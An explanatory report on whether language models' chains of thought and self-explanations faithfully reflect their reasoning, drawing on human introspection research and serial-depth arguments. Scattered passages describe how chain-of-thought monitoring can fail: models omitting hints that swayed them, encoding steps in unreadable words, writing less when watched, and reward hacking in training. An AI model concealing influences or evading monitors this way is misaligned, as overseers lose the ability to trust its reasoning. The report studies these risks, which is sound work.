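# Does the faithfulness of self-reports depend on how deliberative the task is?

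## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their answers, either afterwards when a user asks or by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates these explanations as text, just as it generates its answers, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it does describe this. Psychologists have long debated a similar problem in people, and one reading of their evidence is that people report slow, step-by-step thinking better than quick, automatic judgement. It is an open question whether language models follow the same pattern, with explanations that are more faithful for tasks that take several written steps, such as planning, than for tasks they can do at once.

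Addition shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose a model is asked for 29 + 57 and answers 86 straight away. Asked how it got the answer, it may say that it added 9 and 7, wrote down the 6 and carried the 1. That account is true only if the network did carry a 1, and it may not have. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that, for a similar sum, one path in the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but the model's explanation described carrying.

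In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the working before the answer. They illustrated this with 29 + 57: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; so 86. A truthful account of how the model got this answer can repeat those lines if the model used them. But a model that could produce 86 without any working could also write the columns without using them. So a truthful account of the instant answer has to describe events inside the network correctly, while a truthful account of the written sum has to be right that the model used the written steps to reach the answer.

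### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the model runs its network once on the input text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This run is called a *forward pass*. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers, each working on what the layers below it computed. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same number of sequential steps for easy and hard questions.

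A model therefore produces an immediate "86" in one or two passes. The column method takes dozens, and each pass can use the output of earlier ones. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add when they wrote out their working, but even the largest model in that experiment, with a billion parameters, failed without it. Those models are tiny by 2026 standards, but newer transformers still have a fixed number of layers, which limits them most on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

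A *chain of thought*, or CoT, is reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can draw on while answering. People first obtained it by asking for it or by showing the model worked examples. A *reasoning model* is specifically trained to reason at length before it answers, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and, in its pure form, does not grade the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, think this matters for trust. When an ordinary model reasons on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as everything else it writes. Rewarding only final answers puts no such pressure directly on the chain of thought, though it can add some indirectly. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, every frontier model now reasons.

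### Three kinds of self-report

A *self-report* is any text a model generates that describes how or why it reached an output. A chain of thought is a self-report that the model generates while working on the task, so it describes the process and may also be part of it. For example, when a model adds numbers in written columns, the columns can be an accurate report because the addition took place in them.

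An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account that the model gives once its answer is fixed. The explanation can't influence the answer, so nothing in how the model works forces the two to agree. The model can still draw on what it has already written, so the explanation may amount to a summary after a long chain of thought, whereas an instant answer leaves no written reasoning to summarize.

An *introspective report* is a model's statement about its own internal state, decision weights or likely behaviour that nobody could read off text the model has already written. For example, in one experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. A model might also state how heavily it weighed price against location in choosing between flats. An outsider who guesses well could often get such statements right,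 so researchers look for *privileged access*, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer could not infer from the same text and behaviour.

### Faithful is different from convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The story about carrying the 1 is very plausible, since a schoolteacher would say the same, but it may still be false for the instant answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that misdescribes how the prediction was made. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation.

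They also concluded that human readers should not grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They objected to yes-or-no verdicts because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks. A method might do well on judging the tone of film reviews but badly on answering questions. This report asks such a question about deliberative tasks.

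Because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, researchers use substitute measures of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions can change with the measure. A popular one is prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model cites a patient's age as the reason for its diagnosis, that explanation should help an observer guess its answer for a similar patient of a different age. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is informative, but it does not quite show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model that adds correctly says it carried digits from column to column, an observer can use that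 explanation to predict its answers to other sums, even if the model adds in some other way.

### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

For chains of thought there is a finer vocabulary. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat a reasoning episode as three pieces of text: the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer travels from P through C to A. In unfaithful reasoning some of it takes a shortcut from P to A. They ask three things of a faithful chain of thought:

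- *Necessity*: the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that changing C changes A. Only an experiment that interferes with the reasoning can establish this.
- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning contains enough to settle the answer. Formally, the entropy H(A | C), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read only the reasoning, is low.
- *Completeness*: for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. Formally, the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.

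Reasoning can have one of these properties without another. In the earlier column sum, anyone who reads the working can see that it ends in 86, so it is sufficient. But if an experimenter deletes the carried 1, so that the columns come to 76, and the model still answers 86, the working was not necessary. Reasoning that passes the necessity test is *load-bearing*. Reasoning is *performative* if the model has internally settled on its answer but the text still reads as though the matter were undecided.

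The opposite case, reasoning that is necessary but incomplete, is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to diagnose a patient from laboratory values in unfamiliar units, which it cannot do without first converting the units in writing. The patient's age can then influence the diagnosis within a single forward pass, without the text mentioning it. A reader would see genuine, necessary reasoning but miss one of the reasons for the diagnosis. The paper's experiments found omissions of this kind.

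Researchers disagree about how much an omission should count. They usually look for omissions with a *hint test*, in which the experimenter plants a cue in the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and checks whether a model that switches to B says why. Jia and colleagues treat not mentioning the hint as a clear failure of completeness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any narrative of it must leave things out, and that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly by changing the argument the model writes, even when the argument never mentions the hint.

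This last finding shows that the formal definition and the usual test can disagree. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided case for B, and that case then produces the answer, the reasoning screens off the prompt and counts as complete by the formula, even though it tells the reader nothing about the professor. Evidence that the text carries an influence therefore does not settle whether the text mentions it, or vice versa.

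Jia and colleagues checked their metrics on two models, using cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. One of their necessity metrics, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the reasoning, ranked the models in the opposite order, and they judged it unreliable. They may be right, but the reversed ranking alone doesn't show it. They say the properties are independent, so a model that acknowledges hints more often need not rely more on its reasoning.

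### What "deliberative" can mean

People who call a task deliberative may mean that it needs *serial steps*, each of which uses the result of the one before. An example is following a ball under three cups through twenty swaps. But a model doesn't always need to write the steps down, because a short enough chain fits inside one forward pass. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude has to identify the spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Anthropic found that it did both steps without writing either down.

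They may instead mean that the task is *hard for this model*. Recalling the year of an obscure treaty is hard for a model if the treaty rarely appeared in its training data, but there are no steps to work through, and writing at length will seldom help. Difficulty also varies between models, while the logical structure of a task does not.

Or they may mean that the model *produces long reasoning*. The length depends partly on settings. *Exstill* cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose users can set how much effort it spends. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 lengthened its answers to the same mathematics competition problems from about 4,600 tokens to 11,400. The extra text helped, since the model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the length of the reasoning doesn't show which parts the model needed.

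Here, a *deliberative task* is one on which a given model needs written intermediate steps to succeed, and a *single-pass task* is one the model can do without them. The same task can therefore be deliberative for one model and single-pass for another. Bürger and colleagues measure this by counting a chain of thought as necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer less than 1% of the time when made to reply immediately.

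Four standard test sets recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that take between two and eight steps.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- BIG-Bench Hard: 23 varied tasks, many of them logical puzzles, on which earlier language models scored below the average human rater.
- GPQA: 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that other people would struggle even with a web search.

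Whether any of these tasks is deliberative depends on the model. A stronger model may solve a GSM8K problem in a single forward pass when a weaker one has to write out its reasoning.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that deliberation makes reports faithful, meaning that when a model needs written steps to do a task, its account of how it did the task can be trusted. The literature already contains a similar claim. According to Bürger and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought becomes monitorable once it is necessary. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning or actions.

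The weak claim is that reports are faithful when the model had to work through the reported steps in text. The reasoning behind it comes from Korbak and colleagues, who argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They add that other relevant reasoning may never be written down, and that a model may also write out reasoning it didn't need to, simply because it tends to. Reasoning written out for that reason is a much less dependable source of information.

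The patient's age shows how the two claims differ. The strong claim is false if age influences a diagnosis that the model could not have reached without writing, but the writing never mentions age. The weak claim can still be true in that case, because age did not have to be written down to influence the diagnosis.

The weak claim is worth testing because, although a step that had to be in the text will be there in some form, a model could in principle use words in a sense that no reader would guess. The claim is also of little practical use if a model can mostly handle the things people most want to know about, such as biases, hints and motives, in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues conjecture that an influence will show in the reasoning once the model has to devote enough consecutive forward passes mainly to it. They don't specify how many passes would be enough.

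The weak claim also covers much less than "self-reports" in general. It applies directly to chains of thought, and to after-the-fact explanations only so far as they repeat a chain of thought correctly. It does not support the faithfulness of introspective reports, because what they describe was never in the text.

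## What people can report about automatic and effortful thinking

Psychologists often distinguish automatic from effortful thinking, and theories built on this distinction are called *dual-process* theories. Automatic processes are fast, can run at the same time and need not be conscious. Effortful processes are slow, go one step at a time and require attention. For most adults, remembering their mother's maiden name is automatic. The name comes to mind at once, and if asked how they remembered it, they can usually say only that it just came. Multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head is effortful, and most people can describe roughly how they did it.

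Examples like these suggest that people can report effortful thinking but not automatic thinking. However, it isn't always obvious which kind someone has done. Suppose Mary's father has five daughters, and four of them are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. Many people immediately say that the fifth is called Nunu, but she is Mary. Psychologists use trick questions like this to measure how much people reflect, assuming that right answers take reflection and tempting wrong answers don't. In the two studies in *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people thought aloud as they answered such questions. The assumption held for most answers but not all, so the type of question is only a rough guide to how a particular person answered it.

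### Explanations based on shared theories

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson raised the most influential doubts about people's reports. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions to problems, including problems they have worked hard on. They did not say that effortful thinking is easier to report.

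In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because shoppers tend to look at everything before they choose. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

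In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

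These were quick, easy judgements, so they might show only that automatic thinking is hard to report. But Nisbett and Wilson also relied on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to work much harder. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but Maier kept asking for a different one. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked about the room and casually set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

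Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Many said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some people had seen a useless hint, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord, before the useful one. Although they had thought hard about the problem, all of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the useful one had not.

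Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people say why they did something, they usually judge what would be a plausible cause, using theories common in their culture, rather than consult a memory of how they did it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may simply know that people tend to enjoy parties with guests they like. An outsider could have given the same explanation, even if giving it feels like looking inward. The explanation will be right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one.

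Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. They asked women to read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence and three other qualities, then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, the observers, never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

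The table gives the correlation between the effects readers reported and the effects the details actually had. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

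Readers were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had applied the same theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, essentially the test for privileged access, in which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

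Their account also suggests why effortful thinking might seem easier to report. They noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, to some extent, how heavily they weighed different pieces of information. They attributed this to training, since both groups study explicit rules for such judgements and could recite them without looking inward. Much deliberate thinking follows rules that people have learned in words, so they could also report it accurately by reciting those rules.

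### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their experiments had limits. A cue such as position may have been only part of the cause, so people who named something else were not always wrong. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people might conceivably report their thinking more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them mid-thought or told them in advance to watch it.

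Smith and Miller went further in their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They objected that no evidence could refute the theory and that it never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also argued that it defined causes in a way that put them out of people's reach. An experimenter discovers that position matters by comparing many shoppers' choices, but each shopper sees one row of stockings and makes one choice. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant with what they considered the right statistical tests, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own thinking. They recommended that researchers ask when people have this access, instead of whether they ever do.

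Nisbett and Wilson had said that people describing their own thinking better than observers can would count against their theory, so the complaint that no evidence could refute it is not quite fair. But the job application was a poor test of this, because the observers were already almost perfect on intelligence and the readers had no room to do better. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes the related objection that agreement between the two groups is a confounded test of whether people have access. If both groups are right, they may still have reached their answers in different ways. It also describes the 1977 review as selective and argues that people may have given the answers they thought the experimenters expected.

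Peter White reviewed the dispute in *Knowing More about What We Can Tell* (1988) and found it inconclusive. He argued that researchers had no agreed way of distinguishing a mental process from its results, and that the accuracy of people's causal explanations was a poor measure of introspection. He had earlier suggested that people report a process more accurately when they remember the events in it, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence for this.

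### Reporting what people attend to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave a more detailed account of when people have access to their own thinking. They treated a spoken report as the product of a mental process that psychologists can model like any other, and asked what information a person has available when giving the report.

Their model relies on two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to or has just attended to. Long-term memory holds far more, but people have to retrieve an item from it before they can report it. People can therefore report what they are attending to now, but they can report what they attended to earlier only if they stored it and can retrieve it. They can't remember something that never entered their attention, so they have to infer an answer when asked about it.

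In arithmetic, for example, an adult who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer directly. The two numbers and the 7 pass through short-term memory, but the process that retrieved the 7 does not. To multiply 17 by 45, the same person might work out that 7 times 45 is 315, carrying a 3 on the way, then that 10 times 45 is 450, and add the two to get 765. They can report the 3 and the 315 because they had to hold them in mind for later steps. But they can't say how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because they recalled it directly, as they did the sum of 3 and 4. On this account, effortful thinking is largely a series of automatic steps with reportable results in between. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to describe steps no shorter than a second or two.

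What the person has to do in order to speak also matters. The model distinguishes three levels of verbalisation:

- *Level 1*: the person says aloud what is already in their mind as words, such as "carry the 3". This should not change their thinking or slow it down.
- *Level 2*: the person has to put something else into words, such as a mental image. This may slow them down, but it should not change the course of their thinking.
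- *Level 3*: the person has to select, interpret or explain. Examples are a driver who must report every hazard but nothing else, and a puzzle solver who must give a reason for each move. This can change their thinking, because it calls for information that they might otherwise never have attended to.

Experiments broadly support these predictions. In one that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. In another, people had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. They solved it in fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, apparently because the instruction made them plan. So their reasons may have described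 thinking they wouldn't otherwise have done.

In *Protocol Analysis* (1993), Ericsson and Simon reviewed newer evidence on how reporting affects thinking. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons of people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (r = −0.03, where 0 means no effect). Describing or explaining their thoughts improved people's performance, and all kinds of reporting tended to make tasks take longer. These results indicate that thinking aloud seldom disturbs the task. They don't establish that what people say is complete or even true, because people could perform just as well while leaving out something important.

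### Timing and practice

*Concurrent* reports are made during a task, and *retrospective* reports are made afterwards. A retrospective report can be good if the task was short and the person is asked immediately, because some of what they attended to is still in short-term memory. But storing a new item in long-term memory takes about 8 to 10 seconds of attention, so people forget much of what passes through their minds. Reports become less reliable when an experimenter waits until the end of a long session and asks, "How did you do these tasks?" People may then piece together an answer from a few trials they remember, or describe how they think people should do such tasks.

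The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon considered it much stronger evidence if the person mentions the subgoal unprompted, especially if the subgoal fits the problem and the moves they made.

Practice gradually removes the steps that people can report. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but hides its intermediate results. They estimated that practice typically makes a process about ten times faster, and said that the person no longer holds the results of each step in short-term memory. In one experiment, people learned pairs of items, often by thinking of another item that linked the two. A group that practised for ten more rounds after learning the pairs reported fewer of these links. Experts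 may therefore be able to say less than beginners about how they do the same task.

In another experiment, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same simple way. They came to favour solutions that fitted this pattern but did not report noticing it. When the pattern was more complicated, people did notice it. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people unscrambled the simpler anagrams automatically, without attending to the pattern.

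### Two readings of the same experiments

Ericsson and Simon thought their model could explain most of what Nisbett and Wilson had found. The shoppers could remember looking at the stockings, but they could not remember being influenced by position. To notice that influence, they would have had to compare their choice with the one they would have made had the order been different, and they had made no such comparison. Other experiments asked people how they would have reacted to something they had never seen, which they couldn't answer from memory either.

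They also reread Maier's results. The people who failed to mention the hint were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. This suggests that people can report an influence if they attended to it as part of a sequence of thoughts. It doesn't explain why people who had seen both hints credited the wrong one. Shared theories would explain that, because a weight on a cord looks more like a pendulum than a swinging cord does.

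Ericsson and Simon also blamed the delay between the task and the question. This part of their reply is weaker because, according to Nisbett and Wilson, the experimenters usually asked immediately, often within seconds. The kind of question is a better explanation.

There is also good evidence that concurrent reports match what people do. In a card-sorting experiment, people stated a rule before placing each card, then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The rules were simple, though, and people acted on them immediately. The result shows that people can report a rule they are about to follow, but not that they know what made them think of it.

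The two accounts have much in common. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They denied only that this amounts to observing the process itself. When an acquaintance explained that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, they pointed out that he still couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's. Ericsson and Simon agreed that people have nothing to report about this kind of retrieval. The main difference is that Ericsson and Simon thought psychologists could learn a great deal by collecting intermediate results.

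### Effortful tasks with poor reports

Ericsson and Simon found that people tend to fall silent or leave things out when a task is very demanding. Speaking competes with the task for attention, so people may report least when they are working hardest. We would expect the opposite if effort itself made reports accurate.

People can also give made-up reasons when they reason deliberately. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans demonstrated this in 1975 with a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show a B, another letter, a 3 and another number. The task is to choose the cards that could show whether a rule is false. If the rule is "if there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other", the right choices are the B and the number that isn't 3. Most people wrongly choose the B and the 3. If the rule instead says that there is *not* a 3 on the other side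 of a B, the B and the 3 are correct, and most people choose them.

With the negative rule, people tended to say, correctly, that they were looking for a card that would break it, but with the positive rule the same people said they were trying to show it was true. Wason and Evans argued that in both cases people simply picked the cards that the rule mentioned and then found a reason that fitted. If they had understood the need to look for counterexamples, they should have done so both times. The task looks deliberative and the explanations sound logical, but the explanations probably played little part in the choices. A justification is also a Level 3 report, so Ericsson and Simon would not have expected it to be a simple record of people's thoughts.

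Insight problems, whose solutions seem to arrive suddenly, are another difficult case. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks found that thinking aloud made people less likely to solve such problems but did not affect their success on analytic problems, which they could work through step by step. They concluded that insight depends partly on processes that people can't put into words, and that talking interferes with them. Both kinds of problem take effort, so effort can't explain the difference. Analytic problems may be easier to talk through because they yield partial results.

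But the evidence on insight is mixed. When Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg looked for the same effect in 2004, thinking aloud did not make people worse at an insight problem. A much older study of block puzzles, which Ericsson and Simon cite, found that people's spoken thoughts always included steps leading up to solutions that had felt sudden. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes describe a continuing debate over whether insight needs special unconscious processes or only ordinary ones. They also point to a problem with the methods for testing whether talking interferes at all.

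People's reports of how they do even simple arithmetic can be doubtful. An adult may remember that 6 plus 7 is 13, or may work it out from 6 plus 6. Psychologists often ask people which they did and check their reports against response times, since working out a sum generally takes longer than remembering it. In 2001, Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft gave instructions that led some people to expect to remember answers and others to expect to work them out, and the strategies people reported shifted accordingly. When a process lasts only about a second and may produce a single intermediate result, people have little to remember and are easily influenced by what the experimenter seems to expect.

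People can explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. They then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, except that on some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. People had looked at both faces a few seconds earlier, so attending to something does not guarantee an accurate report of it, especially when a plausible reason is in plain view.

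Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme had continued the work of the 1977 paper, although it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research. Choice blindness was useful for such a programme because researchers could be certain that some of the participants' explanations were false.

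### Choices between several attributes

Recent research on everyday choices is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with weights they had estimated from the choices.

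The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80. It was 0.86 when each person saw a different set of homes, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films. When the researchers described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of only 0.44 on average. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had weighed them all or relied on only one. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly in every respect, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

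Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The choosers still did better, by 0.17 on the correlation for homes and 0.25 for films, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that people have privileged access to their own choices. It isn't conclusive, because someone may know from past experience that they hate small homes without observing how they made these choices. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against that explanation.

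Ericsson and Simon's model would predict good reports under these conditions. The attributes were in plain view, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and they were instructed at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. However, people had to summarise 100 choices after making them, which is the kind of general report that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. The summaries were better than the model would suggest, perhaps because many people followed the same simple policy throughout.

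About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute. They had the least to weigh up, but their reports were typically the most accurate, with correlations close to 1. This is partly because one attribute is easy to name, and the average correlation for everyone else was still 0.75 in the first study and 0.82 in the second. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more effort makes reports more accurate.

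The results also do not contradict the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people knew they were considering, not whether a home's position on the screen had swayed them. They suggest that future studies use subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes, and test whether people can report the change. Until someone does this, the evidence for accurate introspection covers only the reasons that people know they are considering.

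### What the human evidence predicts

The human evidence suggests that effort matters mainly because effortful thinking usually produces intermediate results that people have to keep in mind. If so, what people can report should depend on those results rather than on effort itself. For example, someone may try hard to judge whether two shades of blue are the same, yet be unable to say how they decided. Counting out coins takes little effort, but the person can report each coin because they keep a running total. People should also report more faithfully if they describe the steps as they go, before they forget them or replace them with a plausible story.

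Even a good report of the steps may leave out why an idea came to mind. Someone solving Maier's problem could truthfully describe tying a weight to the cord and swinging it, and still be wrong about where the idea came from. If language models resemble people in this respect, with written tokens serving roughly as working memory, their reports should be most accurate about intermediate results they had to write down and use. Their reports should be much less reliable about why they wrote one thing and not another, however difficult the task.

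## Which tasks a model must write out and which it can do in one pass

A model has to write down intermediate results only when a task takes more work than it can do in one forward pass. Newer models can do far more in one pass than older ones, so they need to do this less often.

### The argument from serial depth

A transformer layer can use what the layers below it computed for the current token and, because the model stores those results, for earlier tokens. It can use what a higher layer computed only if the model expressed that result in a token it wrote, which the lower layers then process in the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of serial steps has to go through the text at some point.

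Suppose there are a hundred numbered boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box, and the prompt lists what every box holds. The model has to start at box 7, follow the slips for 30 links and name the box it reaches. Suppose one pass can follow 12 links. The first pass follows 12 links, and the model writes the number of the box it has reached, say 43. The second pass follows the next 12 links from box 43, and the model writes 88. The third pass follows the last six links and produces the answer. The model therefore needs three passes and has to write at least two intermediate results. In general, if a pass can follow k links, a chain of n links takes at least n/k passes, rounded up, and the model has to write an intermediate result after each pass except the last.

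Researchers test real models on puzzles like this. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed lookup chains of up to ten links without writing anything first, and made no errors.

The limit applies only to steps that have to happen one after another, and some tasks that look serial are not. In the game with three cups and twenty swaps, a network could combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and so on through the twentieth. Repeating this leaves ten combined swaps, then five, three, two and one, so the network needs five rounds instead of twenty steps. A person watching the cups can't do this, so the number of steps a person takes is a poor guide to the number a network needs.

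Researchers have tried to state the limit as a number. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed in 2026 to measure a system's *opaque serial depth*, the longest path through its computation that never passes through something people can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a rule for counting. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17),

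where *width* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, *length* is how many tokens it is reading, and both logarithms are rounded up. A network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens to read has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the text becomes twice as long, the depth rises by only 60, whereas twice as many layers would double it. A long chain of thought doesn't raise it at all, because every written token ends one opaque path and starts another.

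### What the text can still leave out

In the example, the model has to write down the numbers 43 and 88 in some form, but not necessarily as "43" and "88". It could in principle write "Tuesday" for box 43, if its later passes interpreted the word the same way. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models first learn to predict human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They warn that extensive reinforcement learning could weaken this habit, since it rewards whatever text leads to the right answer. Redwood Research's measure doesn't cover this risk, because it counts ordinary text as readable even if later training has made a model's chain of thought unintelligible.

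The written reasoning can also be incomplete, as it was about the patient's age. If the prompt says the user hopes the answer is box 12, the network can take this into account while it follows the chain, without writing anything about it. The serial-depth argument implies only that work too long for one pass must leave a trace in the text.

Models may also write more than they need. Most would probably list all 29 intermediate boxes, although two would be enough. Deleting the seventh might make no difference, because the model can get from the sixth to the eighth in one pass. So a chain of thought can be necessary as a whole even though most of its sentences are not.

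### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might be informative to an observer. The model may need to write out its reasoning to do the task (necessity), or it may not need to but tend to do so anyway (propensity). Reasoning written out of propensity is often useful. For example, models that cheat in training have written "Let's hack" first, though it isn't clear that they needed to. But the tendency can change if a developer penalises long reasoning, which may teach a model to skip steps it used to write. A model might also write less if it learns that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues add that the usual tests of faithfulness don't distinguish necessity from propensity, so a model that does well on them may not keep doing so.

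In 2025, Emmons and colleagues drew a related distinction between a chain of thought that computes the answer and one that rationalises an answer the network has already computed. Bürger and colleagues report their view that earlier experiments in which models concealed influences used tasks that did not require a chain of thought, so the text could be a rationalisation. Many of those experiments used simple hints, which a model can use in a single pass.

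If a model can't reach an answer without writing, its chain of thought can't simply be a rationalisation of that answer. But a chain of thought can also be computation when it isn't necessary. A model that could have answered 29 + 57 immediately may still copy the answer from the column-by-column working it wrote out. Testing the model without that working shows only that it can answer unaided, not whether it used the working when it had written it out.

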